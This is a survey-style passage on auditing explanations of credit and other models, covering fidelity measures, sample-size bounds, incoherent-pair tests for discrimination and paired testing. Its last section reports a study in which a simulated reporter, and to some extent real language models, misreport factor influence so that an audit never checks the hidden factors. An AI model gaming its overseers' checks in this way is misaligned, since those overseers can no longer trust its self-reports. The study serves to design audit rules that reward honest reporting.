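An auditor can also run a second explanation method on the same case and compare the results. The researchers behind *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) asked practitioners what they counted as disagreement and derived six measures from the answers. The simplest is feature agreement, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) writes as

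FA = | top(E₁, k) ∩ top(E₂, k) | / k

where top(E, k) is the set of the k most important features in explanation E. Rank agreement counts only shared features that hold the same position in both lists, sign agreement only those that push in the same direction, and signed rank agreement only those that do both. The last two measures compare the ordering of features more broadly: one is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

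Suppose SHAP and LIME both rank income and debts as the top two features for the refused applicant. SHAP gives −30 for income and −20 for debts. A version of LIME that uses raw amounts gives weights of 3 for income and −4 for debts. Feature agreement is 1, rank agreement is 0 and sign agreement is 0.5. Both explanations are correct, but they differ because SHAP reports contributions and LIME reports weights.

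Disagreement between two explanations does not prove that either is false, because sound methods can differ for several reasons. Agreement can also mislead if the methods share an assumption. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.971 between two methods that explained the same neural network and used the same rule for choosing a reference case. An auditor should treat that agreement as closer to one piece of evidence than two.

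If the auditor can see the weights of a simple model, they can compare an explanation with those weights instead of with a second explanation. Even then, the measures compare only order and sign. Rawal and colleagues point out that any explanation would score the same against a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 as against one with weights of 0.02 and 0.01, although the first model nearly ignores its second feature.

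### Scrambling the model

An explanation that describes a model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a neural network's output. In the first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

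When the network's weights were randomized, maps made from the plain gradient changed, as they should. Maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a model. With some other methods, the maps still looked similar, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the randomization began. People judging by eye could have mistaken a map of a randomized network for one of a working network.

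Later work made these verdicts less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task and the data, and Guided Backpropagation passed on purpose-built tasks. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, cite studies in which the result also depended on the order of scrambling and the measure of similarity.

A clear failure shows that the explanation does not depend on what the model learned, so it can't help anyone find out what that was. A lender that gives every applicant the same explanation would fail. But the check is easy to pass. A lender that reported every scorecard weight with its sign reversed would pass, because its explanations would change whenever the weights did.

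This check requires access to the model's parameters, and the version with shuffled labels also requires the training data. An auditor with only query access could scramble their own model and test the same explanation method on it. This might show that the method is bad, but it wouldn't show that the provider used it.

### Two audits that combine the checks

El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran an audit with several of these checks on four public datasets of network traffic. The models were a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model. The explanation methods were LIME, SHAP and two methods for neural networks, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They tested a standard version of each method and one adjusted to respect the rules of network traffic, such as the rule that the longest packet in a connection can't be shorter than the average packet.

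They kept six measures separate, because a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another.

| Measure | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the model | Correlation between importance and the effect of replacing top features | Changed sign in 5 of 12 LIME comparisons after the adjustment |
| Repeatability | Overlap of top features across runs | Six perfect scores for standard LIME became an average of 0.575 after the adjustment |
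| Stability under attack | Similarity of explanations before and after an attack on the model, with rule-breaking values repaired | Best method averaged 0.452, where 1 is identical direction |
| Agreement | Rank correlation across 66 pairs of model and method per dataset | Averages from 0.256 to 0.309 |
| Usefulness | Dropping low-ranked features and retraining | One method removed 90.5% of inputs for a loss of 0.89 points in F1, a measure of accuracy |
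| Cost | Time per explanation | 6.7 milliseconds for adjusted DeepLIFT, about 1.7 seconds for adjusted LIME |

The drop in repeatability to 0.575 is hard to interpret. The adjustment repaired the invalid altered cases but also changed how LIME samples, so a more varied sample may explain part of the drop. Still, the result shows that a perfect score can depend on a setting few people would think to report.

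The audit also comes with a theorem about when two models must leave identical records. If the models give the same answers on every valid input, and the explanation method runs with the same random seed and submits only valid inputs, then the queries, answers and final explanation are the same for both. If the method also reads gradients or other internal values, the models must agree on those too. The same holds for any later check that also uses only valid inputs.

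This closes one way for a lender to cheat. A lender could build a model that treats real applicants unfairly but gives fair answers on impossible files, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. An explanation method that submits such files might report those fair answers, but a method that submits only valid files can't be influenced by them. By the theorem's converse, if even one invalid query can affect the result, two sets of answers that match on every valid query can produce different explanations. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often their methods made invalid queries, and only the adjusted LIME and one version of SHAP repaired the altered cases directly.

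The second audit, *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026), examined models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar, using 253 records with 83 features. Three models had an AUC above 0.99, which means they almost always ranked cases in the right order. The researchers explained 30 test cases with SHAP and LIME. They measured stability by making small random changes to each case ten times, and fidelity by removing the top 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features. They then averaged stability and fidelity into a single Trust Score.

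The main finding is that very accurate models can have flat or empty explanations. For XGBoost, fidelity was about 0.62 whether the researchers removed 3 features or 82. They attribute this to overconfidence, arguing that the model's predictions shift by a similar amount whichever features are removed. The result could also mean that the model relies on very few features and that SHAP and LIME had found them all. Removing three features at random would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

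There is a bigger problem with the fidelity score, which the paper defines as

F = 1 − | f(x) − f(x without the top features) | / | f(x) |

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. This equals 1 when removing the top features changes nothing, although the text treats a score near 1 as evidence that they matter. LIME scored 0.984 on the neural network after the removal of its top three features, so the prediction had moved by less than 2% on average. Ralinirina and colleagues take this to mean that the three features are important. By the usual logic of a removal check, it suggests the opposite.

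The stability score has the constant-explanation problem. For some cases, SHAP gave all 83 features a value of zero under XGBoost, which made the stability formula undefined. The researchers added a tiny number to every value to make it computable. Any two all-zero explanations then counted as perfectly stable because they were identical, which helped SHAP reach a stability score of 0.978. The zeros should also have prompted a simpler check of whether the model's output in those cases was exactly average, since all-zero SHAP values can only be right if it was.

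SHAP on XGBoost had a higher combined Trust Score (0.799) than SHAP on the neural network (0.729), but some of the XGBoost explanations were blank, which the score does not show.

Providers could exploit this kind of freedom. Seth and Sankarapu warn that people can tune an evaluation's settings until a method does well. An auditor can reduce the risk by fixing the measures, replacement values and pass marks before seeing any results. Shanklin and colleagues suggest justifying each of these choices by the explanation's purpose. They tried this on a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in its refusal letters. The legal setting supported some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

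## How much data it takes to check that explanations match the model

An auditor who has chosen a measure and a pass mark still needs enough cases to apply them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many are needed for one basic check, whether each explanation matches the model's decisions in the region it covers. They assume the auditor has only a random sample of real cases, each with its decision and explanation. The number needed depends mainly on how small the regions are. The check is feasible for rules that each cover 5% of applicants, but it can be infeasible for explanations that hold only for cases very similar to a single applicant's.

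### Regions, rules and errors

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write the explanation for case x as a pair (Rₓ, gₓ), where gₓ is a simple rule that imitates the model inside the region Rₓ. For an anchor, the rule is a single decision. For LIME and gradient methods, it is a linear formula that holds inside a ball. The ball's radius is unstated, so the auditor would first have to get the provider to commit to one.

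The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

L(x) = Pr( gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ Rₓ )

Here f is the model and x′ is a person drawn at random from the population. The refused applicant's anchor has two conditions, one on income and one on debts. If 4,000 of the lender's 80,000 applicants meet both and the lender approved 120 of them, the local loss is 3%.

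Averaging the local loss over all applicants would hide an important difference. An average of 5% could mean that one applicant in twenty got a completely wrong explanation, or that everyone got a slightly inaccurate one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore set a limit γ on the acceptable local loss, and define the explainability loss as the share of people whose explanation reaches or exceeds it:

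L_γ = Pr( L(x) ≥ γ )

With γ = 0.1, the applicant's anchor passes. An explainability loss of 0.2 would mean that 20% of applicants got explanations that are wrong for at least a tenth of the people they cover.

A provider can make any explanation pass by shrinking its region. If the region contains only the applicant, the local loss is zero, but she learns nothing except her own decision. If the region contains everybody, the explanation has to be a simple rule that could replace the model. No size in between is obviously right. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure how hard the explanations are to audit using locality (λ), the smallest share of the population inside any one region.

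Locality can fall quickly as explanations become more specific. If half the population meets each condition in a rule and the conditions are independent, a rule with five conditions covers about 3% of people, one with ten covers about 0.1%, and one with twenty covers about one person in a million.

### The auditing algorithm

The algorithm uses one part of the sample to test the explanations given to the other part:

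1. Split the sample into a small part and a large part.
2. For each person in the small part, find everyone in the large part who falls inside the region of that person's explanation.
3. If there are enough of them, calculate the share for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. If there are too few, skip the explanation.
4. Report the share of tested explanations whose error is above γ.

The auditor also chooses how much inaccuracy to tolerate. With γ = 0.1 and a tolerance ε1 of 0.1, the audit may misjudge explanations whose true local loss is between 9% and 11%. A second tolerance, ε2, applies to the reported share. If 20% of explanations have a local loss of at least 11% and 26% have one of at least 9%, then with ε2 = 0.1, any reported share from 10% to 36% counts as accurate.

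Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs a sample of at most about

1/ε2² + 1/(λγ²ε1²)

The first term is the number of explanations to test, which works like the sample size of an opinion poll. The second comes from needing enough people in each region. Measuring an error rate to within γε1 takes about 1/(γ²ε1²) people in the region, and only a share λ of the sample may land there.

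For λ = 0.05 and γ = ε1 = 0.1, the second term is 1/(0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 200,000. The first is 100 if ε2 is 0.1. With the constants and logarithms included, the explicit formula in the proof gives about 21.6 million cases for a 5% chance of failure. The auditor tests 33,000 explanations and needs 52,000 people in the region of each.

Part of this is slack in the proof. A sample of about a million would put 52,000 people in a 5% region on average. The proof multiplies this by about 20, because it divides the sample into 52,000 batches and asks for at least one person from the region in every batch. A Chernoff bound, a standard tool for this kind of count, would bring the total down to about 1.1 million. A less precise audit is cheaper still:

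| Local losses the audit may misjudge | Second term alone | Total with the proof's constants | Total with a Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% to 11% | 200,000 | 21.6 million | 1.1 million |
| 5% to 15% | 8,000 | 760,000 | 80,000 |

A supervisor could get 80,000 records from a large lender, but a group of refused applicants could not. If 300 of them pooled their letters, a rule covering 5% of the group would apply to only 15 people. Even if all 15 matched the rule, its true error rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The group would also not be a random sample, and because it would include no approved applicants, every rule that predicts refusal would look perfect.

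If the sample is too small, a provider could exploit step 3 by attaching tiny regions to the explanations it least wants tested, so that the algorithm skips those explanations. The theorem rules this out by requiring a sample large enough for the smallest region. An auditor with a fixed sample should report how many explanations they skipped.

### Why thin evidence doesn't add up

An auditor with data on only two people in each region can't measure any single region's error rate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, combining the weak evidence from thousands of regions does not work either.

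Suppose, for example, that the auditor knows the lender runs either model A or model B. Each model has thousands of equally large regions, divided evenly among four error rates, and the errors are scattered at random within each region.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates in the regions | 1%, 7%, 11%, 13% | 3%, 5%, 9%, 15% |
| Chance that one person contradicts the rule | 8% | 8% |
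| Chance that two people from one region both do | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| Chance that three people from one region all do | 0.097% | 0.106% |
| Explanations over the 10% limit | Half | A quarter |

Model A has twice as many bad explanations as the other model. But an auditor will get the same pattern of results under both models unless the sample includes at least three people from the same region, no matter how many regions it covers. Even then, the difference is small.

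The proof uses longer lists of error rates. With both tolerances at 0.01, each model has 24 rates, and the lists match so closely that 23 people from one region provide no information about which model is running. The auditor must wait until 24 people fall in the same region. This is a version of the birthday problem, in which it takes 23 people to have a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday, and 88 to have the same chance that three do. With roughly 1/λ regions, the auditor needs a sample not far below 1/λ.

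The theorem states that for any auditor who receives at most

n = c₀ / ( ε λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

cases, some model and some set of explanations with locality λ will make the auditor's answer inaccurate with probability at least 1/3. Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. As ε shrinks, the dependence on λ approaches 1/λ, as in the upper bound. The result holds for almost any population with a continuous feature, and the explanations can be as simple as a box with one decision for everybody inside.

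The provider in the proof gives everyone in every region the rule "approved", including the few people it refused, whereas a real anchor always agrees with the decision the person received. Correcting this would not help the auditor in the small example. The shares of bad explanations would become 52% and 29%, and the auditor still could not distinguish the two models using data from two people per region.

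A more serious limitation is that both tolerances must be below 1/48 and, according to the appendix, λ must be below ε2². The theorem therefore doesn't apply when every region covers more than about 0.04% of the population, as in the 5% example.

### A newer bound for anchors

Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, fill much of this gap for anchors. They ask how many cases it takes to estimate the average decision in each person's region, which for an anchor gives the local loss directly. Up to logarithms and constants, the answer is

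(α₁ + α₂) / ε

where ε is now the average squared error. Both α₁ and α₂ are sizes of sets of cases in which no case lies in another's region. For α₁, every combination of decisions on the set must be possible, given what the auditor already knows about the model. For α₂, each case must have someone in its region who got the opposite decision.

If the rules divide the population into 20 equal groups, neither number can exceed 20. Estimating the error rates to within about one percentage point, a squared error of 0.0001, then takes a sample on the order of 20/0.0001 = 200,000, the same as in the 5% example. No algorithm could need much less data in the worst case, because the upper and lower bounds differ only by logarithmic factors.

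Bressan and colleagues also show that λ can make an audit look harder than it is. A few extremely narrow explanations would push λ close to zero without making the audit much harder. If at most α cases can all lie outside one another's regions, then people whose regions each cover a share λ of the population or less make up at most 2λα of the population. With α = 100, for example, at most 2% of people can have regions that cover 0.01% of the population or less.

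Bressan and colleagues also show that an auditor who knows the model well enough to predict every decision may still need a large sample, because the local loss also depends on how many real people of each kind are in the region. Access to the lender's code would therefore not replace data on its applicants. They leave open whether this holds for linear rules, such as those implied by LIME.

### Twenty features and fifty

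Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which explanations that imply linear rules can be accurate only over tiny regions. Each person is described by d features, and the population lies on three concentric spheres in d-dimensional space. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. The provider explains a decision on the outer sphere with a ball around the case and a linear rule that applies inside the ball.

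A large ball contains wide, curved patches of two neighbouring spheres. The patches are so close together that no flat boundary can separate them, and any linear rule misclassifies at least a third of the people on them. Since these patches hold at least half the people in the ball, the local loss is at least 1/6. To get a lower loss, the provider must choose a ball that contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population.

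Putting this value of λ into the lower bound, with both tolerances at 0.01, gives these sample sizes:

| Features | 1/λ | Limit listed in the appendix | Limit with the theorem's extra factor 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 billion | 84,000 | 8.4 million |
| 50 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

The two limits differ because the appendix first gives 1/(2592 λ^(1−8ε)), while the theorem and a later step of the proof also divide by ε. The proof works with the extra factor, so the larger limit is the better one to use.

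Combining the two theorems is only an illustration, and nobody has proved that auditing linear explanations on the spheres takes 8.4 million cases. The sphere theorem is about balls with linear rules, while the lower bound is about boxes with a single decision inside and a model built to defeat the auditor.

With 20 features, the number of records required could be anywhere between 8.4 million, which a national credit agency may well have, and the sample the algorithm needs, which is about 10¹⁵ before constants for γ = 0.1. The illustration therefore does not show that an audit with 20 features is impossible. With 50 features, even the smallest figure in the table is more than a hundred million times the number of people alive.

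The example is also very artificial. With 20 features, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is less than a millionth of their radius, so a refused applicant could get approved with a change to her file too small for any bank to notice. The number of features alone does not determine how hard the audit is. The scorecard also has 20 features, but its boundary is flat. If the lender explained each decision with the true weights and the 600-point threshold, one linear rule would be correct for every applicant. Then λ would be 1, and the second term of the upper bound would fall to 10,000.

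### When an auditor can check anchors

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations and that only an auditor with more access could. Their theorems support this for explanations that each apply only to a tiny region. The evidence that regions are tiny in practice is weaker, because they did not measure locality on any real dataset. Besides the spheres, their evidence is that a saliency map follows the outlines of one picture so closely that the linear rule behind it would hardly work for any other natural picture. This is plausible for images, but it is little evidence about credit files.

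They make an exception for anchors on tables with few features, because the anchor method searches for rules that cover as many people as possible. For example, the two census anchors from Dasgupta and colleagues covered 7,438 and 1,690 people. The published version of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's paper notes that an anchor's sufficiency corresponds directly to its local loss, so these two had error rates of about 5% and 2%. If the people they covered are random samples, the margins of error are at most 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points, which puts both anchors safely below a 10% limit. An auditor needs tens of thousands of people per region only to judge explanations close to the limit, or to guarantee the result for thousands of explanations at once.

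An anchor can also stay easy to audit when the model has many features, provided the rule mentions only a few of them. A two-condition rule may cover 5% of applicants whether the lender's model uses 20 features or 200. Anchors for images don't have this advantage, because the method tests them by superimposing parts of the picture on other pictures, and the region an anchor covers therefore consists mostly of images that nobody would submit.

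Since the provider chooses the regions, a supervisor could limit the data an audit needs by setting a minimum region size. If every explanation had to cover at least 1% of applicants, λ could not fall below 0.01. Some providers would then find that no simple rule fits their model over a region that large and would have to send explanations that fail the check, which would be useful for the supervisor to know.

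### SHAP values and collected decisions

SHAP explanations don't state the region where they apply, so none of these sample sizes apply to them. In the published version of their paper, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg name SHAP as a subject for future work. They have since studied a related question with Günther, Szabados and colleagues in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026).

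One way to define an informative explanation starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible and that would give her the score she received. It then keeps only those that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce fewer combinations of outputs than the full set could on some random sample of other cases. If they can still produce every combination, she has learned nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

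SHAP values are uninformative in this sense if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The same is true if the recipient knows that the model adds up one function per feature, as the scorecard does, but each function can jump up and down arbitrarily often. SHAP values become informative if she knows that the tree's depth is limited. Günther and colleagues find the same division for the other methods they study. Gradients, for example, are informative only if they can't change too abruptly from one case to the next.

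Günther and colleagues find that an anchor that is right for 95% of the people it covers is uninformative for trees of any depth, because they ask what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Any finite set of people who contradict the rule could, in principle, all belong to the other 5%. The auditing algorithm can still test such an anchor, because an auditor with a random sample can reasonably accept a small risk of error. If 3,000 of the 7,438 people in the census example had contradicted the rule, the auditor could have rejected the 95% claim.

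A random sample of decisions is much less useful for checking SHAP explanations. In the version that Günther and colleagues study, an applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for files that share at least one exact value with hers. If all features are continuous, a random sample will contain no such files. The auditor can still estimate the average and check that the SHAP values add up to the right total, but can't use the sample to check how the provider divided that total among the features. To check the division, the auditor would have to assume that the model is simple or submit mixed files, such as one that combines the applicant's income with another applicant's debts.

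### Auditors who choose their cases

An auditor who can query the model does not have to wait for people to fall into a region by chance. By submitting about 18,000 random cases from inside one region, the auditor can measure the error rate of that region's explanation to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however small the region is. Choosing realistic cases is difficult, because local loss is a share of real people, so the auditor must know what applicants in that region look like.

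*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) gives auditors a method for finding the region around a case where an explanation is accurate enough. The method draws a cube around the case and submits cases from inside it to the model. If the explanation is accurate enough for all of them, the method tries a cube up to twice as wide. If it finds a failure, it tries a narrower one. It returns the widest cube in which it found no failure.

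The simplest version samples the cube evenly. Its chance of missing the worst failures is at most e^(−QF), where Q is the number of queries and F is the share of the cube in which the explanation does about as badly as it does anywhere. If F is 1%, 300 queries have a 95% chance of finding such a case. If F is one in a million, the auditor needs about three million queries for the same chance. A more elaborate version submits additional cases near the worst results so far.

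The amount of data needed depends on how rare the failures are, not on how many people fall inside the cube. But Dhurandhar and colleagues also apply a stricter test than local loss, since one failure is enough to reject a cube, even if it occurs on a file unlike that of any real applicant. A lender could fairly object to failing an audit for that reason.

There does not yet seem to be a lower bound on the data needed to test explanations when auditors choose their own cases. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves one for auditors who choose cases to test whether a model treats groups equally. Yadav and colleagues study an auditor who chooses cases and uses explanations to test the model, but they leave incorrect explanations to future work.

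An auditor with full access to the provider's stated procedure could rerun it. However, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that the provider could still have tried other procedures and not disclosed them.

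## Testing a stated reason by changing the case

An auditor who can choose cases can test the reason given in a refusal letter by looking for a second case in which the same reason applies but the model decides the other way. This does not require measuring how well the reason matches the model across a whole region. The test is worth doing even after an explanation has passed a fidelity check. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that providers can give high-fidelity explanations that understate a model's unfairness.

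### Why one explanation is not enough

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their white shoes. A woman he turns away can check that her shoes are white and that she was refused entry, but not whether he would have admitted someone of another skin colour in the same shoes.

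Le Merrer and Trédan require a reason to imply the decision, meaning that the model must make the same decision in every case where the reason is true. If a reason meets this requirement and mentions only permitted features, the decision did not depend on a forbidden feature such as race or sex.

Suppose the refused applicant receives the anchor "income below £32,000 and debts above £14,000: rejected". She can confirm that she meets both conditions and that the lender rejected her. But the requirement covers everyone who meets them, and she knows only her own case. Her letter would look the same even if the lender approved every man with her income and debts.

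No method could extract more information from a single case, because whatever the decision, some model that uses only permitted features would have made the same one. An honest lender could therefore have sent the same letter. With two possible outcomes, exactly half of all models that use only permitted features would have made the same decision.

### Incoherent pairs

Suppose the auditor resubmits the rejected applicant's file with only her sex changed, and the model approves it. Any reason that mentions only permitted features is true of both files or of neither, so it can't imply a refusal for one and an approval for the other. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair.

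They prove that a model uses a forbidden feature if and only if it has at least one incoherent pair. A model that ignores the forbidden features always gives the same decision to two cases with the same permitted features, so finding an incoherent pair proves that the model uses a forbidden feature. Conversely, if a model has no incoherent pair, the permitted features alone determine every decision, so the model uses no forbidden feature.

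The auditor may still miss a case where the forbidden feature changes the decision. With 20 yes/no features, one of them forbidden, there are 524,288 pairs of cases that differ only in the forbidden feature, and the model's decision could change in just one of those pairs. An auditor who tries 10,000 pairs at random and finds no change has good evidence that the forbidden feature rarely changes a decision, but only checking every pair could show that it never does.

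Even when the auditor finds a pair, it is proof only if the auditor knows every feature the model uses, because a difference in an unlisted but permitted feature could explain the result. The same model must also answer both queries, and its decisions must not be partly random. Submitting the unchanged file twice is an easy way to check for randomness.

Proxies are also a problem, which the journal version of the paper (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) explicitly sets aside. If the lender uses postcode as a stand-in for race and the auditor counts postcode as permitted, changing the applicant's race on the file does not affect the decision.

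Some providers never claim that their reasons imply the decision. An anchor with 95% precision allows exceptions, and an American lender has to state only the principal reasons. In either case, the lender could say that one approved file does not contradict its explanation. But if that file differs from the rejected applicant's only in sex, the pair still proves that the model used her sex, which is the more serious finding.

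### How many pairs an auditor needs

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often such pairs turn up in a 24-feature version of the German Credit data. They trained 30 small neural networks to classify customers as good or bad credit risks, with an average accuracy of about 77%. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner. For each network, they set aside 50 customers and replaced each one's forbidden features with those of each of the other 49 in turn. They then counted how often the classification changed across the 2,450 altered files.

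They then calculated how many pairs an auditor would have to try for 99% confidence of finding at least one. If a share p of pairs is incoherent and the tries are independent, the chance of missing them all in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 1% gives

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

For all four features together, p is 4.25% and n is just over 106, so the auditor needs 107 pairs, compared with the published figure of 160.

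| Feature changed | Classifications that changed | Published number of pairs | Pairs for 99% | Pairs for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 | 368 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 | 160 |

The published figures are higher because they correspond to 99.9% confidence. At that level, all five match the formula exactly if the figures for age and employment are swapped. The journal version has the same numbers.

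The calculation uses the average over 30 networks, but an auditor tests one model. For sex and status, the standard deviation was 0.51 percentage points, almost twice the average, so some networks must have changed their answers much less often than others. If a network changed its answer in only 0.05% of pairs, the auditor would need about 9,200 pairs for a 99% chance of seeing at least one change.

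However, many of the experiment's swaps changed nothing. When a feature had only two values, roughly half or more of the swaps put back the original value. An auditor who always entered the other value would probably need fewer pairs.

More extreme values also changed the classification more often. When Le Merrer and Trédan gave one forbidden feature a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100, 8.09% of the altered files got a different classification, compared with an average of 1.45% for realistic swaps of a single feature. However, a provider can more easily recognise artificial files as a test, and might block the sender.

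Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user can't realistically detect a false reason. That seems right for someone who can apply for a loan only once. Detection is much less difficult for an auditor with query access, who could submit 1,704 pairs far more easily than collect the million or so records that a precise fidelity audit can take. Le Merrer and Trédan also concede in the journal version that more efficient search methods may exist.

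Applicants could pool their results, but without coordination they would cover the possible cases slowly. For 20 yes/no features, covering every case by chance would take about 14.5 million applications. Applicants would also have to show one another sensitive details such as their savings.

The journal version notes that an auditor can find incoherent pairs from decisions alone. The explanation gives the auditor a claim to refute, but the search tests the model directly and would work just as well if the lender explained nothing.

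### Large and small disparities

Severe discrimination is easier to find because it produces more incoherent pairs. Let b be the approval rate when the files name the favoured group, and let α be the disfavoured group's approval rate divided by b. If everyone approved as a member of the disfavoured group would also be approved as a member of the favoured group, the share of incoherent pairs is b(1 − α).

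Suppose a model approves 50% of files marked "male" and 40% of the same files marked "female". Then α is 0.8, the threshold in the 80 percent rule that American employment regulators use as a sign of discrimination. One pair in ten is incoherent, so an auditor who checks 44 pairs can be 99% confident of finding at least one. If the rates are 50% and 49.5%, the auditor needs 919 pairs.

A model can also favour men in some cases and women in others. In an extreme example, it approves half of each group, and its answers to the two versions of a file are independent. Half of all pairs are then incoherent, but an auditor who compared only the approval rates would miss this because the rates are identical.

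### Matched pairs of people

Investigators used this kind of test on landlords and employers long before they used it on models. The US housing department, HUD, describes paired testing as sending two people with equivalent social and economic profiles who differ only in the characteristic being tested, such as race or disability.

People are harder to test than models because no two visits are identical. *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (Ross, 2002) reports on a 1989 study in which pairs of Black and white testers asked about advertised rental homes. In 17.2% of tests, the white tester got the better answer about whether the home was available. The net difference was 5.5 percentage points, so the Black tester must have gotten the better answer in 11.7%.

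Both the 17.2% and the 5.5% are imperfect measures of discrimination. The first includes chance differences, while the second can be too low, for example if agents avoid showing white testers homes in minority neighbourhoods. Ross describes a remedy called a sandwich test, which adds a second white tester. Any difference in how the two white testers are treated must come from the visits rather than race, so researchers can use it to estimate how much chance contributes.

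Testing employers takes many pairs for the same reason, whereas one pair would be enough to test a model that always gives the same answer to the same file. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large firms. They sampled up to 125 jobs per firm and sent four pairs of applications to each job, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. Employers contacted 24% of applicants overall, and Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. With up to 500 pairs per firm, the researchers could identify 23 firms as discriminating while limiting the expected share of false accusations to 5%.

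Human tests also cost more. According to the Associated Press's *Housing Discrimination* (2013), HUD spent $9 million on a study with more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas, or at most $1,125 per test. At that price, the 107 pairs from the German Credit example would cost about $120,000.

Paired testing costs more than querying the model, but it tests the real process, including any staff who overrule the model. An auditor who sends queries has to trust that the model answering them is the one used on customers, unless the provider can prove it cryptographically. Neither kind of test can detect proxies. Ross points out that paired testing can't detect a policy that puts a minority at a disadvantage if the firm applies it to everyone.

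### Choosing which features to test

An auditor often lacks the resources to test every feature. If the auditor concentrates on the features that the explanation ranks highest, a provider can avoid a test of a feature by leaving it out of the explanation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied this problem in large language models, AI systems that generate text. In their set-up, a model answers a question and then rates each part of the question (a factor) from 0 to 1 for its influence on the answer. The auditor replaces one factor at a time and records how often the answer changes. For each factor the auditor checks, the model pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between its rating and this measured influence. With a true influence Δ, a rating p and n replacements, the expected penalty is

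(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term comes from measurement noise and applies even when the model's ratings are honest. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor makes three replacements. The average penalty per check is 0.083 for an honest rating of 0.5 and 0.333 for a rating of 0. The honest rating therefore has the lower expected penalty if the auditor checks the factor equally often whatever its rating. But if the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, a factor rated 0 is never checked and receives no penalty.

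To measure the effect, the researchers took 200 problems from each of four standard test sets, covering social bias, arithmetic, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. They tested five language models with three replacements per factor, making about 70,000 model calls. They then used the measured influences to simulate a reporter that always chooses the ratings with the best expected score.

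| How the auditor chose factors | Simulated reporter's ratings |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 36.9% of factors falsely rated zero, 63.1% truthful |
| In proportion, with a bonus for each reported factor checked | 63.1% inflated, 0.4% falsely rated zero, 36.5% truthful |
| Equal chances for every factor | 100% truthful |
| 10% of checks spread equally, the rest in proportion | About 98% truthful |

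The 63.1% of ratings that were truthful in the first row were probably for factors that had no influence, where zero was the right answer anyway. Those factors, which the bonus led the reporter to inflate, also made up 63.1%. This would mean that the reporter hid nearly all the factors that did have influence.

Reserving 10% of the checks to spread equally across all factors adds no checks, but 10% is not always enough. If every factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor makes three replacements, then by the paper's formula the reserve must exceed 25% for honest ratings to do better than rating every factor zero. Ten replacements reduce the noise, so about 9% is enough.

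The real language models followed these incentives closely only when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each possible report. They adapted much less when given only a description of the rule. The study is therefore better evidence about which checking rules reward honesty than about why current models give wrong ratings.

A proportional rule can miss a factor that affects a model's answer. In one example, the question described a job interview in which Helen failed the maths questions and John did well, and asked who was good at maths. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated gender as having no influence, so an auditor following the rule would never have tested gender. But the answer changed when the researchers altered gender. The change doesn't establish bias, because the alteration may have swapped the two people's identities, which would also have changed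 the correct answer to "Helen".

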